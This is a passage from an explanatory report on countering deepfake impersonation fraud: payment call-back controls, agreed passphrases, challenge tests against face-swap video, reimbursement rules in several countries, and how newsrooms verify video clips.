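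Fraudsters also supply their own versions of the checks they block. At Fideuram, the chairman knew the real lawyer personally and thought he recognised the cloned voice, so he saw no need to make a call himself. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm then provided the account details. In Singapore, a forged government guarantee replaced the paperwork a businessman would normally expect. A company can counter all of this with one rule that nothing the requester provides, including telephone numbers, lawyers and letters, counts as confirmation.

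A demand for secrecy can also be a sign of fraud. Estrada (2024) recounts in *Every CFO's worst nightmare just came true* that the demand for a secret transaction first made the Arup employee suspicious. Real takeovers also require confidentiality, so a company cannot treat every secret request as fraud. But it can name one person in advance, such as the company secretary, whom staff may always consult about a payment, even if they have signed a confidentiality agreement. An instruction not to consult that person would then break a written rule, and a junior employee would not have to decide whether the boss was behaving oddly.

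### Evidence that the controls work, and what they cost

In 2026 fraudsters posing as the chairman and managing director of a Singapore healthcare company told its chief financial officer, in a Microsoft Teams group chat, to send S$120,000. Their messages were convincing, and they told her to "do it now". She was ready to comply, but company rules required someone to sign a paper payment slip by hand before any transfer, and this stopped the payment even though she had been fooled. A director quoted in *‘Do it now’* (Chua, 2026) said the money would otherwise have gone.

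Survey evidence is broader but weaker. In January 2026, AFP asked 465 finance staff which measures their organisations used against email fraud and how well they worked. About 94 per cent said their organisations verified transfer requests by ringing a number from official records, and 63 per cent rated this "very effective", the highest score for any of the eight measures. Sign-off by senior managers was just as common, but only 52 per cent rated it "very effective".

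These ratings are the opinions of people who run the controls. In the same survey, about 20 of every 100 attempted frauds succeeded. Some of those involved cheques, which a call-back rule may not cover, but staff probably also skip the call when they are busy or the request looks routine. Only 7 per cent of the organisations that had faced fraud reported a deepfake attempt, so the ratings mostly reflect experience with email. That matters little for a call-back, which works the same way against any kind of fake. Companies could test this better by sending their own staff fake requests and counting how many make the call.

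The cost is mainly staff time. A company that makes 50 ten-minute calls a week to check new or changed accounts would spend about 430 hours a year on them, or roughly S$22,000 at S$50 an hour. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Business Email Compromise Scams* (2026) gives at least 414 cases and S$63.9 million in losses between 1 January and early December, an average of about S$154,000. At that average, preventing one loss every seven years would cover the cost of the calls. A few very large cases push the average up, so a small company might take longer to recover the cost.

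The harm from delaying payments is harder to estimate. A held payment can annoy a supplier or endanger a genuine deal, and staff who see a hold cause trouble will look for ways round it. If holds apply only to new and changed accounts, most payments go through without delay.

### Tests during a call

When a person has to decide during the conversation, for example when a relative seems to be calling from abroad and begging for money, a phrase agreed in advance can help. Both people choose it in person, keep it out of email and chat, and replace it after use, since an impostor may have been listening. The quality of the fake makes no difference, because copying someone's face does not reveal the phrase. AFP found that 42 per cent of organisations used shared passcodes for transfers. Of those, 52 per cent rated them very effective, while 22 per cent rated them "somewhat effective" or worse.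 People forget phrases, and the method does not work between strangers.

The Hong Kong government also suggests using the conversation as a test. In practice, this means asking about something only the real person would know. A question about last Tuesday's lunch is safer than one about a birthday or school, because fraudsters can look those up.

An unpredictable request, such as asking the speaker to cover part of their face, tests the software instead of the speaker's knowledge. Govind Mittal, Chinmay Hegde and Nasir Memon of New York University evaluated this approach in *GOTCHA* (2024). They recorded people performing eight kinds of challenge and used live face replacement to make fake versions. The challenges visibly damaged the fakes. Human judges distinguished the fakes from real recordings with an AUC of 0.886, and an automatic scorer reached 0.801. As in most such tests, the judges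 knew they were looking for fakes.

That result applies to the face replacement software the researchers used, and the test becomes less useful as the software improves. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a caller is an impostor, and 95 per cent of genuine callers pass the test. If only 20 per cent of fakes pass, a pass cuts the chance of an impostor to about 2 per cent. If 80 per cent of fakes pass, it cuts the chance only to about 9 per cent, so a pass is almost no evidence that the caller is genuine. The danger is that someone sees a successful head turn and skips the phone call.

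### Who bears the loss

Banks traditionally distinguish between payments a thief makes from a customer's account and payments the customer is deceived into making. Victims of fake directors and ministers make the second kind, and in most countries they bear the loss. Rules that move the loss to banks give them a reason to question payments that customers are determined to make.

**United Kingdom.** Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse people who were tricked into sending money through the two main domestic transfer systems. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities, up to £85,000 a claim. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after the industry objected, The Paypers reports. Firms can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who ignored warnings or were otherwise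 careless. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) found that firms rejected only 3 per cent of claims for carelessness in the first 18 months. Victims received £316 million, or 88 per cent of the money lost in eligible cases.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that these frauds fell by about 21 per cent in value, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. The biggest falls were at firms that had had the most fraud, which suggests that the rule contributed. Receiving banks previously had little financial reason to care about money arriving in a fraudster's account. Many now monitor incoming payments and look for accounts that exist only to pass on stolen money. Some hold risky transfers, and specialist staff ring customers to talk them out of a payment.

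The new controls cost the industry an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. But losses on international payments, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule had pushed all of that extra fraud abroad, the net benefit would become a net cost of £10 million to £22 million. Frontier Economics could not establish how much fraud had moved. Its main estimate also counts only frauds that victims reported within six months, so it provides little information about slow investment frauds like those that begin with a fake endorsement.

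The British rule would not have covered Arup or Fideuram, which are far too large to qualify. An individual who lost as much as the Singapore businessman could reclaim only a few per cent of the loss.

**European Union.** In November 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which does not apply yet. Banks will have to refund customers deceived by fraudsters posing as the bank, if the customers report the fraud to the police and the bank. The refund right does not cover customers deceived by a fake minister or chief executive. Receiving banks will also have to freeze suspicious payments. Online platforms will have to compensate banks for refunds if they knew about fraudulent material and left it up, and the largest platforms will have to check that advertisers of financial services are authorised to offer them. These platform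 duties would address the fake investment adverts more directly than the refund rule.

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the customer before a transfer if they don't match. This can expose a fake supplier, but not a fraudster who gives the true name of a company set up to receive the money.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, makes a bank cover certain losses if it neglected its duties against scams. If the bank met its duties but a telecoms company neglected its own, the telecoms company pays. Otherwise the customer does. Banks must send transaction alerts, let customers freeze their accounts at any hour, and block or hold payments when someone is rapidly emptying an account. But the framework covers only phishing, where fraudsters trick people into giving up their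 login details and then take the money. Chua reports that eight in ten scam victims in the first half of 2026 handed over the money themselves, so most victims fall outside it.

Singapore relies more on intervention. Since July 2025 the police have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone who seems about to pay a scammer and won't listen to warnings. In a two-month operation, police and five banks used automated tools to disrupt more than 400 scam attempts, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Joint Operation Between The Anti-Scam Centre And Five Partnering Banks* (2026). Police and banks can also sometimes recover money that has already been sent. The Singapore Police Force's *USD 12.8 Million Recovered From Business Email Compromise Scam* (2026) reports that the petrochemical company got back all US$12.8 million with help from the Cambodian police.

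In the United States, federal law protects consumers against electronic transfers they did not authorise, but generally not against transfers they were tricked into making. For business wire transfers, state commercial law usually leaves the loss with the customer if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure. A bank that confirms a finance director's identity has done what the law requires, even if the director has been deceived. Since June 2026, Nacha, which governs the network behind most American direct deposits, has required participants to monitor for fraud, including fraud by email impersonation. These rules do not make banks bear the loss, and they do not cover wires, which fraudsters used in 49 per cent of the email frauds in the AFP survey.

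### How newsrooms verify a clip

Verifiers usually begin by looking for the earliest copy of a clip, because a real clip cannot show an event that happened after it was first posted. They search for individual frames, compare the posting times, and contact the person who posted first. Someone who really filmed an explosion can usually send the original file and footage from the seconds before and after, and say where they were standing.

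Verifiers next try to find the place by comparing hills, towers, road markings and shop signs with satellite pictures and street photographs. Then they check the time against weather records and shadows. If a man 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow 1.8 metres long, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, because the tangent of that angle is the height divided by the length. At a known place, that angle and the shadow's direction narrow down the date and the hour.

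They also look for recordings from other angles, which are hard to fake consistently, and ask who was there. After a large explosion in a city, there should be footage from several phones, calls to the fire service and people with broken windows.

The BBC's *Anatomy of a Killing* (2018) used the landscape and satellite pictures to work out where and when a video was filmed. The video, which spread in July 2018, showed soldiers leading away two women and two small children and shooting them. Cameroon's government dismissed it as fake. Reporters from BBC Africa Eye, the broadcaster's investigative team for the continent, matched the ridge in the background to hills near Zelevet, a town in the far north of Cameroon. Satellite pictures showed that one building in the video did not yet exist in November 2014 and that another was gone by February 2016. A footpath in the video appeared only in the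 dry months from January to April.

The reporters then used the soldiers' shadows to date the killings to between 20 March and 5 April 2015. The shadows would have been nearly the same in September, but the footpath ruled that month out. The reporters also identified three of the soldiers. The government announced arrests, and in 2020 a military court sentenced four soldiers to ten years in prison.

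This work showed that a real recording was real, more persuasively than any detector could have, but it took more than two months. Fact-checkers needed only a day for the fake Riyadh tower, but a typical post on X collects most of its views in less time than that. Much of the delay would remain even with faster computers, because witnesses may be asleep or afraid to talk, satellites may not have photographed the place that week, and a checker who finds no match on the first hillside has to try another. A newsroom can protect its own audience by waiting, but the clip keeps spreading elsewhere.

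Matching landmarks does not expose a fake that extends a genuine photograph, so the checker needs other recordings or witnesses. If the street in a video is invented, the checker can search for it indefinitely, and failing to find it does not prove that it doesn't exist.

Private scenes are even harder to check. A clip of a politician taking money in a hotel room may show only a wall, a lamp and two people, with no shadows from the sun, no footage from other cameras and no outside witnesses to check it against. The politician will deny it whether or not it happened, and the other person may be working for whoever made the clip. Verifiers can check hotel bookings and the politician's diary, which may show that the meeting was impossible. If these records don't rule it out, verifiers have only the word of the person who supplied the video.
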